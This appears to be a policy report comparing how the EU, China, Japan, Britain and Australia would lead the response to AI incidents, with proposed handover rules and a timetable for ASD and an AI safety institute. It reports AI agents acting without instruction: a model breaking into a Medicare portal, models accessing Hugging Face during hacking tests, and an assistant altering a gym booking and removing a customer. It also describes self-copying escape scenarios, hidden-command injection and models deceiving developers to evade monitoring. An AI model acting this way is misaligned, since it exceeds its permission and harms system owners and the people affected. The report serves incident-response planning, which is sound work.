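Two networks connect the national bodies. In the CSIRTs network, technical staff can compare evidence and warn each other about a weakness. EU-CyCLONe is for the officials who manage cyber crises, and it prepares information for political decisions. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides the secretariat for both. In the most serious crises, the country holding the Council's rotating presidency can bring governments together through a separate political arrangement. None of these bodies can order a national agency to act.

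In the European Union, AI has its own law, the AI Act of 2024, and a different set of authorities. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. National market surveillance authorities, which usually work to keep unsafe goods off the market, supervise most products that use AI.

Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as some medical devices, report to the market surveillance authority where the incident happened, by a deadline that depends on the harm. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, so national authorities may have had little practice applying them.

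An incident could go without a full investigation under both the cyber and the AI arrangements. Suppose an AI agent entered a Belgian health website without being instructed to and read only aggregate statistics. The Belgian CSIRT might see this as a minor breach. It might also not count as a "serious incident" under the AI Act, which requires harm such as death, serious damage to property, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights law. Each authority could follow its own rules correctly without either of them checking what else the agent had entered.

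The AI Office might still hear about it, because the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers also covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. It would then need to warn the cyber officials. That warning would have to pass through few people, because the AI Office is in the same Commission department as the EU's cybersecurity policy staff, and the Commission takes part in EU-CyCLONe. But this depends on colleagues talking to each other, much as it did between ASD and the Coordinator in Australia.

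If a model failed in several countries at once, each market surveillance authority might see only a few odd cases, and the AI Office would be best placed to notice the pattern. National health ministries would still have to look after the patients.

### China

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 listed AI security alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster. *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, an Open Forum article by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, calls China the first country to prepare explicitly for AI incidents at the national level. The article adds that national guidelines set severity levels for AI incidents and a four-phase response.

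Grundy and Sadler, who are campaigning for Australia to write a similar plan, do not identify which Chinese body would lead. Naming a hazard gives officials a reason to prepare for it, but a listing alone is not enough, as Australia's slow response under its own cyber entry showed.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) would probably lead the response to many AI incidents in China. Under a national plan from 2017, it coordinates the response to cyber incidents, while the industry and public security ministries handle their own parts of it. The government can also set up a national command headquarters for the worst incidents. A technical centre, CNCERT, monitors threats and helps with the response.

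The CAC also regulates generative AI services, so if a Chinese chatbot caused a cyber incident, the body coordinating the response would also be the company's regulator. But its experience is mostly in online content and data, so it would need other specialists if someone had used a model to work on a biological weapon. Much of China's technical expertise on AI safety is in universities and state-backed research institutes.

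If ministries disagreed about who should lead, the Communist Party leadership could decide. The CAC is also the office of a party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, which gives it more authority over ministries than Australia's Coordinator has. Senior leaders should be able to settle disputes quickly once they know about an incident. The arrangement may be less effective at getting them early warnings, especially if local officials or companies expect punishment for reporting bad news.

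### Japan

Japan's AI Safety Institute supports other bodies and is not set up to command them. It describes its work as helping the government with research and standards, acting as a hub for expertise and cooperating with similar organisations (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). Its secretariat is in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public agency that also works on cyber security.

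Twelve ministries and five other organisations take part in the Japan AI Safety Institute, which places government policy under a liaison meeting led by the Cabinet Office. The meeting's members include the National Security Secretariat and the national cyber centre, which the government replaced with a more powerful National Cybersecurity Office in July 2025. Many of the officials who would have to cooperate in an AI emergency therefore already have a reason to know each other, although the meeting's job is to review policy.

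The Japan AI Safety Institute's main contribution to incident response is a proposal, the AI Incident Response System (AI-IRS). The institute published it in January in its *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026). Nimura, the institute's chief researcher, presented it in May in a set of slides, *AI-IRS* (2026). The institute calls it a "conceptual framework", so there is no working system yet for people to report to.

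Tests before release cannot show everything an AI system will do once it interacts with real users and other software. Nimura therefore proposes keeping the usual steps of cyber incident response and adding two abilities that AI systems need. Observability lets responders see the inputs and outputs of each component, so they can find where something went wrong. Controllability lets them stop only the affected components while people take over that work to keep the service running.

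If a hospital used an AI agent to book appointments and order medicines, for example, staff with good controls could stop the orders and leave the bookings running. Without those controls, the hospital might have to either keep using a dangerous system or shut it down entirely. Nimura also wants organisations to test themselves by recreating real incidents, because repeating the pre-release tests would miss failures that nobody had expected.

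Better observability might have helped a lot in the Medicare case, since OpenAI did not notice at the time that its model had entered the portal. Controllability would have helped only if somebody had been watching, since the agent was there for about an hour.

To help organisations cooperate, Nimura recommends common data formats, agreed procedures for containing an incident and an early warning network. Companies would also share a list of the components in their AI systems, so that others could check whether they used the same faulty model. An early warning network might have helped Australian officials learn sooner that OpenAI's models had been in several government websites.

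But Nimura does not say who would run the network or who would decide that an incident had become a national matter. His slides cover whether systems are ready, and he notes that the framework does not specifically describe how to judge whether organisations are ready. For an incident involving a computer system, the National Cybersecurity Office would be the natural coordinator. JPCERT/CC, an independent centre that helps Japanese organisations with cyber incidents, could do some of the technical work. The Cabinet Secretariat, which serves the prime minister and coordinates ministries in a crisis, would probably settle any dispute.

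### The four systems compared

| Question | Britain | European Union | China | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads? | The department for the service affected; the NCSC coordinates most major cyber incidents; unclear for AI failures since DSIT's abolition | Each member state's own authorities | Unclear for AI; the CAC coordinates on cyber incidents | Unclear for AI; probably the National Cybersecurity Office if a computer system is involved |
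| Who does the technical work? | The NCSC, with the Government Cyber Coordination Centre for government systems | National CSIRTs, which share information through a network | CNCERT and the ministries concerned | The affected organisation, with help from bodies such as JPCERT/CC |
| Where is the AI expertise? | The AI Security Institute, in the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | The AI Office and, for products, national market surveillance authorities | The CAC, universities and research institutes | The AI Safety Institute, with its secretariat in a public technology agency |
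| Who resolves a dispute over the lead? | The Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister's Office and leads in the meantime if necessary | Each national government; no EU body can impose a lead | Probably the party leadership | Probably the Cabinet Secretariat |

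## Which department should lead when an incident does not fit the cyber rules?

No single department is the right lead for every AI incident, because the people who could stop an outbreak and the people who could stop a runaway model work in different places. But a government can decide in advance who takes charge first. For Australia, the best choice is probably the National Cyber Security Coordinator, who should quickly hand over the lead if the harm is not mainly to computers.

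Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, recommend choosing a lead institution for each class of AI crisis before one happens. This would require few resources. They cite research showing that governments built their response networks during, not before, the 2007–08 financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attack and Covid. They do not say which institution should lead for each class.

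### Four designs

In a cyber-led design, the Coordinator leads every AI incident. Nobody loses time classifying the incident, and the Coordinator's office already has staff used to calling technology companies. The Australian Government's cyber plan separates technical repair from consequence management, so the Coordinator could ask the health department to look after patients without giving up the lead. Few officials have openly argued for this design, but many have talked as if it were already in place. The Medicare review's terms of reference and OpenAI's apology both treated the event as a cyber incident.

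In a harm-led design, the health department leads on a biological threat and the Treasury on a market failure. Britain's lead department model works roughly this way. The lead department knows the people affected and often has legal powers over the sector. PM&C came close to endorsing this design when it found that AI would change risks across many hazards and left each hazard with its existing lead agency.

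Australia's current list of hazards would need changes before a harm-led design could work. The 2024 framework from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) lists energy shortages, transport accidents and space weather, but not a failure in banking or financial markets. If AI trading agents caused a market crash, the Treasury would lead only if PM&C chose it under the rule for unlisted hazards.

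In an AI-hazard design, AI has its own entry on the government's list of hazards, with a named lead and a national plan. The main benefit is that some agency has to prepare. China is the usual example. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), its plan lists AI security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", but this does not by itself name a lead. Some of the detailed work on AI emergencies came later from a cyber body, the cybersecurity standards committee TC260, which adapted China's usual four-stage emergency system for AI.

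In a centre-led design, the prime minister's department leads from the start. It can settle disputes between departments and speak with clear authority to a foreign government or a company's chief executive. The White House created a central task force for AI, and Britain's Cabinet Office leads temporarily when no department is the obvious choice. But central departments have few operational staff, and they would soon lose patience with reports of minor incidents, such as a stray AI agent on a government website.

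PM&C can also get involved without taking over. Under the Australian framework, it can set up and lead a policy group alongside the operational response if a sudden change in the threat could have serious consequences for the country. In the Medicare case, such a group could have considered what to demand from OpenAI and whether to warn other governments, while the Coordinator kept the lead.

### Grundy and Sadler's case for an AI crisis plan

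Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler have made the fullest public argument against relying on the cyber arrangements. Their article came out in February 2026, four months before the OpenAI model entered the Medicare portal. Open Forum identifies Grundy as a policy officer and Sadler as the chief executive at Good Ancestors, an Australian charity that works on the country's biggest risks. Sadler previously worked on disaster planning.

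An article in The Strategist gives two examples of AI crises that it argues fall outside the definition of a cyber incident. An AI crisis here means a threat to public safety or national security that involves a frontier AI system. If a model guides someone through making a biological weapon, nobody has breached the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a computer system. If a model escapes its operator's control and copies itself, the harm comes from the model's own actions, not from a compromised system.

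Grundy and Sadler expect two main problems if officials use the cyber arrangements anyway. First, the response will involve the wrong people. Diagnosing a misbehaving model takes developers, data centre operators and AI safety specialists, most of whom have never dealt with Australia's emergency managers. Without them, officials will struggle to understand the incident, and it will be unclear who leads.

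Officials will also have the wrong plan. In an AI crisis, the useful steps might be to restrict access to a model, change its settings, return to an earlier version, or ask the companies that supply its computing power to act. Officials need to know in advance who can authorise each step and which essential services it would disrupt.

They therefore want to add an AI entry to the framework, with an accompanying plan. Officials would build relationships with developers through existing groups such as the Trusted Information Sharing Network, set up lines of communication with the United States, and practise for incidents that spread across several sectors.

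The biological example is convincing. The example of a model copying itself out of a developer's network is weaker, because the copying would have exposed the company's most valuable files. That would probably be a cyber incident in Australia, where the definition does not require an attacker. The practical point still holds, because the cyber entry also covered the Medicare incident, and the response was slow anyway.

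The article does not say which department should lead, which is a serious gap in a proposal about unclear leadership. The industry department is one candidate, because it houses the AI Safety Institute and already leads on one listed hazard, incidents at offshore petroleum facilities. The planned AI safety regulator is another, because it would receive developers' incident reports. But a company may be less open with the official running the response if that official can also penalise it.

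### Three objections to a new category

One objection is that an AI category would create its own boundary disputes. An AI agent that breaks into a government website now fits the cyber entry. If AI were also on the list, the same event would fit two entries, and officials might spend the first hours of the response arguing about which one applied.

The framework already handles some overlaps by excluding cases, as when the public health entry leaves out terrorist incidents. An AI entry could cover only incidents in which the response depends on changing or stopping a model. A fraud in which a chatbot wrote the emails would then stay with the police. This would reduce the number of disputes, but officials would still have to judge whether the response depends on changing or stopping a model before they knew much about the incident.

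The second objection is that AI is involved in too many unrelated harms. A market crash and a disease outbreak need different responders, even if a model contributed to both. Mengesha and colleagues have tentative evidence for this. They assessed which government capabilities different AI crises would need, and found that the number of indispensable ones varied about as much within a class of crisis as between classes. If a class such as "loss of control" is already that varied, responders can infer even less from the label "AI" alone. But this was a small pilot in which the team's own members rated only 13 of 65 capabilities.

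Grundy and Sadler could reply that someone has to deal with the developer in all these cases. That is a good reason to prepare for that work together, but a weaker reason to give every AI incident the same lead department.

The last objection is that existing teams already have staff and experience. According to an audit of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's framework, the government used it between 2020 and 2023 for Covid, floods, cyclones, cyber incidents and disasters overseas. A new AI team would have no such experience and would have to recruit from the small number of people who understand frontier models.

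But practice helps less when the next crisis is different. An influenza pandemic topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet Mengesha and colleagues note that the country had not prepared for people who spread Covid without symptoms. Global Shield Australia, an advocacy group, told Home Affairs that AI would "test—and potentially break—existing governance arrangements". The influenza example also counts against a narrow AI plan, which might prepare Australia for a different AI crisis from the one that occurs.

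A compromise would be to write an AI plan without creating an AI lead. The Australian framework already includes plans that support the response to many kinds of crisis, such as one for accepting help from other countries. An AI plan could list contacts at each developer, ways to limit a model and the people who can authorise those limits. The health department could use it in an outbreak, and the Coordinator could use it after a break-in. This would provide most of what Grundy and Sadler want while avoiding most of the boundary disputes.

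Their charity, Good Ancestors, had previously suggested a smaller change. It advised a 2024 parliamentary inquiry to mention "AI crises" alongside terrorist attacks, floods and bushfires in the official explanation of new cyber laws (*Cyber Security Legislative Package*). It also warned that AI risks could come from critical infrastructure as well as threaten it, for example if someone misused the cloud computers that run AI systems.

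### Testing the designs on four scenarios

The table shows who would lead in the first hour and where a handover would probably follow. "AI lead" means whichever agency the government named in an AI entry.

| Scenario | Cyber-led | Harm-led | AI-hazard | Centre-led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model enters a government system | Coordinator; no handover | Coordinator; no handover | AI lead; to the Coordinator if a human attacker was behind it | PM&C; to the Coordinator if the incident is routine |
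| A model helps someone make a pathogen | Coordinator; to counter-terrorism or health at once | Counter-terrorism or health; possibly from one to the other | AI lead; to counter-terrorism or health at once | PM&C; to counter-terrorism or health |
| A model copies itself beyond its operator's reach | Coordinator; no handover unless other harm follows | No obvious lead, so probably NEMA; to another agency once harm appears | AI lead; no handover unless other harm follows | PM&C; to an agency with technical staff |
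| A model that many services use suddenly fails | Coordinator; to NEMA if the effects are extreme | Several departments; PM&C would have to choose one | AI lead; to NEMA if the effects are extreme | PM&C; to NEMA if the effects are extreme |

#### A model enters a government system

The Medicare case is a real test of this scenario. The Coordinator was already the right lead under both the cyber-led and harm-led designs, but still did not hear about the incident for nine days. An AI entry might have helped analysts recognise the incident from OpenAI's email, which Information Age quotes as containing the words "An OpenAI model identified a way". An analyst who had practised with an AI plan might have noticed those words, but in September the email looked like an ordinary bug report. Once someone had raised the alarm, it would have made little difference whether the Coordinator or an AI lead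 took the call.

#### A model helps someone make a pathogen

Suppose a developer reports that a user in Melbourne has been getting a model's help to grow a dangerous virus, and nobody is ill yet. Which department should lead depends largely on the user's motive, which officials are unlikely to know in the first hour. The framework defines terrorism as an act or threat meant to advance a political, religious or ideological cause, so an act driven by a private grudge would not count. The agriculture department would have a claim to lead if the target were livestock, and the foreign affairs department would have one if the user were overseas.

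The existing list therefore creates a dispute over which department should lead in this case, even without an entry for AI. Specialists could find out how useful the model's answers were and whether other users had asked similar questions. But the user would still know what the model had taught them after it was shut down, so the police and health officials would matter more. An AI lead would be nearly as poorly suited to lead the response as the Coordinator.

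#### A model copies itself beyond its operator's reach

Mengesha and colleagues use a similar example, in which an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible for responding, and what legal powers the government would need to stop it. A harm-led design works badly here because the model may not have harmed anyone yet. By the time officials could tell which department's sector it was harming, there might be many more copies to find.

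The AI-hazard design does best. In the pilot, existing institutions seemed better able to improvise in biological and cyber crises than after a loss of control. In some loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities were essential, so a single gap could ruin the response. The Coordinator would be a reasonable second choice because tracing the copies would take many of the same skills as tracing an intruder.

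#### A model that many services use suddenly fails

Suppose a model that hospitals, banks and airlines all use stops working. This fits the cyber definition fairly well, since it is an unexpected loss of availability. Under a harm-led design, health, Treasury and transport officials would each have a good claim to lead. They could each contact the developer separately, which would slow down the engineers trying to fix the model.

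Good Ancestors argued in 2025 that Australia's critical infrastructure law should be able to cover AI models once they become essential to society. This would give the government a relationship with the developer before a failure. That relationship would help whichever department led the response, but it would not settle which department should lead.

### A provisional lead and a fixed handover rule

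None of the designs does well in all four scenarios, so the government could choose a provisional lead for doubtful cases and decide in advance when that lead should change. NEMA leads by default on unlisted hazards, which is a limited version of this approach. However, that rule does not help while officials are still unsure whether a listed hazard fits, and it sets no deadline for choosing the permanent lead.

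A fuller rule might work like this:

1. If an AI system may have caused or worsened an incident and the right lead is unclear, the Coordinator leads immediately.
2. The Coordinator calls PM&C, the AI Safety Institute and any department whose sector may be affected, and asks the developer to preserve its records.
3. Certain facts move the lead at once. Evidence that someone is trying to make a pathogen moves it to counter-terrorism officials, an outbreak with no sign of terrorism moves it to health, and extreme disruption across several sectors moves it to NEMA.
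4. Otherwise, PM&C has 24 hours to confirm the Coordinator or choose another lead. If it does neither, the Coordinator stays in charge.
5. After a handover, the Coordinator's office lends staff to the new lead for the next day or two.

The last step is based on the framework's arrangements for extreme crises, which let an agency that hands coordination to NEMA place some of its own staff in the National Situation Room. The 24-hour limit is a judgement call that leaves time to reach a developer in California but limits how long departments can argue.

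In the Medicare case, if an analyst had called the Coordinator when they first read OpenAI's email, PM&C would have had to decide which department would lead by the next afternoon, a week before the Coordinator actually heard about the incident. The rule would have had no effect if the analyst had not called.

NEMA could also be the provisional lead, and would be better in a failure that affected many sectors. The Coordinator seems better overall because most of the control incidents that became public in 2026 involved computer systems, and the Coordinator's office already knows how to work with technology companies. The government could probably make the Coordinator the provisional lead through its crisis policy, but extending the limited use protection to AI incidents with no cyber element would probably take a new law.

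The arrangement has drawbacks. The developer may have to explain the incident twice, and the new lead department may inherit decisions it would not have made. For example, if the Coordinator told the public that patients were safe before health officials had checked, the health minister might have to correct the statement the next day.

A default lead can also make other departments slower to act, because each can assume the Coordinator is dealing with the problem. The Coordinator's staff would get more calls at night about incidents that turned out to be trivial. A fixed trigger could also force a handover at a bad moment, such as when those staff were persuading a cloud company to shut down copies of a model. PM&C could be allowed to delay a handover, but officials would then have to check whether it had done so.

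These drawbacks are probably acceptable, partly because a reasonable choice of lead made quickly may be nearly as good as a perfect one. In Mengesha and colleagues' pilot, getting institutions moving was useful in most scenarios but decisive in only 4%, while containing a model's deployment was decisive in 32%. These figures are rough, but they suggest that officials should not let a first-day debate over who leads delay a call to the developer. The pathogen scenario is the main exception, because even a few hours under the wrong lead could be dangerous. In that scenario, the facts that trigger an immediate change of lead matter more than the 24-hour deadline.

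## What should the signals intelligence agency do, and what should the AI safety institute do?

The signals intelligence agency should find out what happened on the victim's systems and whether a hostile actor was involved. The AI safety institute should find out why the model acted as it did and whether it is likely to do so again. Each needs evidence from the other, and neither should lead the whole response.

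### The technical jobs compared

| Job | What the signals agency brings | What the institute brings | Who should do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking reports day and night | An existing reporting service | Possibly nobody on call | Signals agency, which then calls the institute |
| Forensic work on the victim's network | Long experience | Little experience | Signals agency |
| Attribution to a foreign state | Classified intelligence and allies | A view on whether the model was following someone's orders | Signals agency |
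| Analysing the model's behaviour | Knowledge of attack methods | Knowledge of how models work and fail | Institute |
| Reproducing the behaviour in tests | A safe copy of the system the model entered | Experience of testing models | Institute, using that copy |
| Judging whether it will recur | Knowledge of which other systems are exposed | An estimate of how often the model does this | Institute |
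| Advising ministers | Advice on the threat | Advice on the model | Both, through the coordinator |

Even when a company admits that its own model was responsible, somebody has to rule out a hostile actor, because an attacker could have hidden commands in a web page that the model read. The evidence would be partly on that page and partly in the developer's records, so the signals intelligence agency and the AI safety institute would have to compare what they found.

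Reproducing the behaviour can be difficult. NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*, the programme for its May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, summarises a talk by Kyriakos Lambros of the security company Zenity. Lambros argued that forensic work on AI agents fails unless someone has recorded beforehand the information needed to reproduce the incident. That would probably include the exact version of the model, its instructions, and the tools and permissions it had. If the developer did not keep these, the institute may test something quite different from what caused the incident.

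Models also do not act the same way every time. If each run independently has a chance *p* of a break-in, the chance of at least one in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An agent that breaks in once per 1,000 runs would have only about a 10% chance of doing so in 100 tests, and the institute would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. An institute that saw no break-ins in 100 runs could easily give ministers false reassurance.

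A single incident is also poor evidence of how often such incidents will happen, as Sean McGregor, who runs the AI Incident Database, noted at the same workshop. To estimate the risk, the institute needs to know how many times the agent did similar tasks without causing trouble, and usually only the developer has that number. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University added that existing incident records often rely on second-hand accounts and contain too little information about the systems involved.

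### NIST's two workstreams

The US government's AI Action Plan gave NIST the job of getting AI into the standards, practices and equipment that incident response teams use. The equipment includes "fly-away kits", which responders can take to the site of an incident. In their May slides, Raunak and Cihon proposed to start with two workstreams:

- One would update existing cyber response practices for attacks on AI systems, such as model theft.
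- The other would write recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunction, especially where they harm national security or public safety.

Giving attacks to the signals agency and malfunctions to the institute would have worked badly in the Medicare case, where a model malfunctioned by breaking into somebody else's computer. The institute would have known what to ask OpenAI but had nobody to examine the server. NIST set a better precedent when it planned to run both workstreams through its information technology laboratory and its AI centre (now CAISI).

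The focus on harm is another weakness because it leaves out near misses, which an institute could learn a lot from. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA partly fills this gap.

Speakers at the workshop disagreed somewhat about how much has to change. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services thought the planning cycle stays the same but covers new assets and new kinds of failure. Lambros thought existing plans still apply but fail at particular points. For example, responders usually contain an intruder by cutting off part of a network, but they may need to contain an agent by limiting its permissions. Both views support keeping the signals agency's existing procedures and adding model specialists, which is cheaper than building a separate response service inside the institute.

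### What the signals agency does well

The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) handles cyber threats all year, so its staff get far more practice than an AI team waiting for a rare emergency. The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported that ASD had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%. ASD also said hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea had targeted Australia and its allies.

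ASD's classified intelligence can help even when the intruder was a company's own model. In the Medicare case, ASD could check whether a foreign group had found the same way in, which neither OpenAI nor the AI Safety Institute could easily do. Australian law also allows ASD to intervene in a critical infrastructure company's systems during a serious cyber attack, but only as a last resort and with a minister's authorisation.

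ASD's alliances matter because most frontier developers are American. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, ASD, NSA and CISA published a guide on 1 May 2026 with the cyber agencies of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. ASD also lists a 22 June joint statement by the Five Eyes cyber agencies on how AI increases cyber risk. These agencies already have ways to share secrets and can probably reach each other outside office hours.

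### What it costs to rely on a spy agency

A signals agency spends much of its time looking for hostile actors, and its advice reflects this. On 6 July 2026, ASD's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) published *Defending against AI-enabled cyber attacks*, which describes how "malicious actors" may use AI to find weaknesses and develop attacks within hours. Most of the paper's advice is about keeping attackers out, though it also recommends that a named executive take responsibility for the risks from an organisation's own AI.

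Much of that advice would also work against an agent with no hostile purpose. ASD tells organisations to identify their internet-facing services daily, remove those they do not need, and promptly analyse security logs. If Services Australia had spotted the agent in its logs, it would not have had to wait for OpenAI's email. But the guidance came out 17 days after the entry, so it could have helped detect the agent only if staff had rechecked older logs.

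ASD also knew that AI agents could cause trouble without an attacker. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* lists five categories of risk in the May guide:

- privilege, such as giving an agent too much access
- design and configuration
- behaviour, including goal misalignment, where an agent pursues a goal in ways that people did not intend
- structure
- accountability

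On 24 July, ASD (2026) published a notice about OpenAI models that had accessed Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. On 11 August, ASD (2026) described a smaller case, reported by ABC News, in which a customer's AI assistant altered an Australian gym's booking system. Without the user's approval, the assistant reserved classes earlier than the rules allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. ASD called this an example of goal misalignment. In September, ASD's cyber centre issued an alert, *Risks of AI misalignment to Australian organisations*, with advice on reducing those risks.

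ASD's advice shows that some of its staff understood this kind of incident a month before OpenAI's email. That makes it less likely that the problem was too new for anyone to recognise. More likely, the procedures for handling reports did not reflect that knowledge. PM&C found that they were not designed to identify incidents like this. ASD could fix much of this by telling its duty staff to call the Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute whenever a report involves an AI agent acting without instructions.

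The American NSA has gone further by creating a Super Intelligence Security Center, which helped release the October guidance on control incidents. The NSA's announcement gave three examples of the harm such incidents can cause: unsanctioned network activity, moving sensitive data, and breaking into systems (NSA, 2026). Network defenders are familiar with all three, but control incidents involving payments or machinery would need other specialists.

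It is unclear where the new Super Intelligence Security Center will fit within NSA. Matishak (2026) reported in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that NSA was replacing its directorates with five centres, including one for cybersecurity and another for AI. They should be fully operational by January. NSA's website lists the Super Intelligence Security Center under its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, whose future was unclear in September. A control incident involves both cybersecurity and AI, so NSA will need to decide whether the new cybersecurity centre or the new AI centre handles it.

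Secrecy is a larger problem. DiMolfetta reported in August that NSA was taking a key role in the government's voluntary model-testing programme, but its deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (*NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*, 2026). On 8 December, DiMolfetta reported that the agency would not say whether it had asked AI companies to pause or narrow their cryptography research (*NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, 2026).

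NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, so it could have its own uses for a weakness that an AI model discovers. A developer may therefore hesitate to give it full records of what a model can do. Foreign developers have even more reason to hesitate, which affects Australia's ASD because the companies it most needs to hear from are overseas. Legal limits on how ASD may use the information help with cyber incidents, but they do not remove companies' general reluctance to open their files to a spy agency.

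### What the institute knows and what it lacks

An institute that regularly tests models can tell whether a behaviour is unusual, and is more likely to know which engineer at a developer can answer a technical question. Britain's AI Security Institute was evaluating the latest generation of models in October, after work with leading developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

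An outside institute might never have tested an internal model like the one that entered the Medicare portal. In that case, the institute's working relationship with the developer would be more useful than its earlier test results.

The British government has asked its institute and the NCSC to work out together how to respond to incidents involving AI agents. The Cabinet Office said that a major incident of this kind "could play out quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed for, and that responders would need new expertise. This is the most promising arrangement among the countries compared here, because the two bodies are planning together before an emergency. The work was still under way in October, and the government had not published how the two would divide their duties.

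The American and Japanese institutes have so far contributed mainly guidance, such as the control incident practices and Japan's proposed response system. This can help responders prepare, but writing guidance is different work from responding to incidents at any hour.

Australia's institute has the most left to build. It cannot make a developer hand over records. It may also lack an emergency rota and enough staff with the security clearances to discuss ASD's intelligence.

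These last two gaps should be fairly cheap to close. Four or five specialists could take turns being on call, and only some of them would need high clearances, since most evidence about a model's behaviour would come from the developer and be unclassified. Recruiting people who can reproduce a frontier model's behaviour would be harder, because the developers want to hire them too.

### Should the institute investigate developers it depends on?

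Where testing is voluntary, an AI safety institute needs developers to give it access to their models. If its staff help the government investigate one of those companies, the company's lawyers may restrict what they see next time, and other companies may do the same. This is an argument for the institute to advise on models in general and leave investigations to the police and regulators, because losing early access to new models could be worse than having less help with one inquiry.

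The argument for the institute taking part is that the government otherwise has to rely heavily on the developer's account. OpenAI's account of whether its model had obtained credentials changed in under three weeks. Police officers and network specialists can check a server's records, but they may not know which questions to ask about a model's training or its earlier test runs. The institute employs the people in government who should know what to ask.

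Staying out of investigations would not make the institute independent either. If it is afraid of upsetting a developer, it could also go easier on that developer in ordinary safety tests, where outsiders are less likely to notice. The government can also put pressure on the institute, as concerns about CAISI's informal reporting to the White House suggest.

Australian officials have not settled this question. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet wants staff exchanges with frontier developers, but also wrote that "collaboration and accountability" must work together. When the government announced the AI safety institute, the law firm HSF Kramer expected regulators to use the institute's help to test the safety of individual AI systems. That would make the institute part of enforcement in practice, even without powers of its own.

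The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which investigates why air accidents happen, offers a useful model. It can compel people to answer questions, so airlines have to cooperate whether or not they are on good terms with the investigators. Because the bureau does not assign blame and the law restricts the use of its reports in court, airlines also have less reason to fear that their answers will be treated as admissions of fault.

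The AI Safety Institute should probably take part on similar terms. It would establish what the model did, why, and how likely it is to happen again. A regulator or the police would decide whether anyone broke the law and would gather their own evidence for a prosecution. The separation would never be complete, since a regulator could use the institute's findings to work out where to look. But developers would have a clearer promise than they have now.

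Mandatory access to AI companies' models would help the institute more than good relations with the companies. Bot Mutiny, citing the Guardian, reports that the Australian government is considering requiring AI companies to allow independent evaluation of their models. If that becomes law, a company could not punish the institute for an unwelcome finding by denying it access. The institute would still need rules about its staff. For example, someone who has just returned from a placement at OpenAI should not investigate OpenAI, however honest they are.

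### Dividing the work in a control incident

Suppose a developer calls ASD at 2pm on a Friday to report that one of its agents entered a federal government website a week earlier. Nobody told it to. The agent read aggregate statistics and has finished its task, and there is no sign of a hostile actor. The National Cyber Security Coordinator leads the response. A workable timetable, counting from the developer's call, might be:

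| Deadline | What ASD owes the Coordinator | What the AI Safety Institute owes the Coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | A phone call passing on the report, even if nobody has checked it | The name of the specialist on call |
| 4 hours | Whether the weakness is still open, and confirmation that the website's owner is keeping its logs | A list of the records the developer must keep, including the model version, instructions, permissions and activity logs |
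| 24 hours | Whether the website's logs match the developer's account | A first view of how unusual the behaviour is, and whether similar agents are still running |
| 3 days | Any evidence of a hostile actor or another intruder, and a list of similar government websites at risk | Whether the developer's records show hidden commands, and a plan for tests |
| 2 weeks | A full account of how the agent got in | Test results, with the number of runs and a range for how often the behaviour may recur |

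The exact deadlines are a matter of judgement. The one-hour call matters most, because it lets the Coordinator involve other officials while technical staff are still checking the report. The 24-hour answers would arrive in time for PM&C to confirm the Coordinator as lead or choose someone else. ASD and the institute should also say what they do not know. For example, if they say on the first day that they have not seen the developer's logs, the Coordinator knows to ask for those next.

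If the two bodies disagree, the Coordinator should give ministers both views, because a single agreed sentence could hide the difference. For example, ASD might reasonably regard the website as safe once engineers have fixed the flaw, while the institute still thinks the agent is dangerous because it could break in elsewhere.

Services Australia opened OpenAI's email at 2.12pm on Friday 11 September. If it had called ASD immediately and this timetable had applied, the Coordinator would have known by about 3.15pm and had a first view of the model's behaviour by Saturday afternoon. The institute would have needed someone working that weekend. OpenAI had already offered a briefing and supporting evidence, so that person could have started asking questions on Friday, 11 days before Services Australia did.

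If ASD then found that an attacker had hidden commands in a web page, it would take over the search for the cause, and the police would probably join. The institute should keep testing, because the same trick might work on other copies of the model.

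## How should a developer's warning reach the government?

A developer that finds its model has entered someone else's computer system should probably warn the government and the system's owner within about a day, even if it does not yet know why. Several laws set deadlines for developers to report incidents, but most would not have covered the Medicare case, mainly because they define an incident by deaths, injuries or very large losses.

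### The existing rules

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It covers any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, a threshold meant to capture only the most capable models. The company must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four kinds of event:

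- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or their theft or alteration, if this results in death or injury
- harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if this causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

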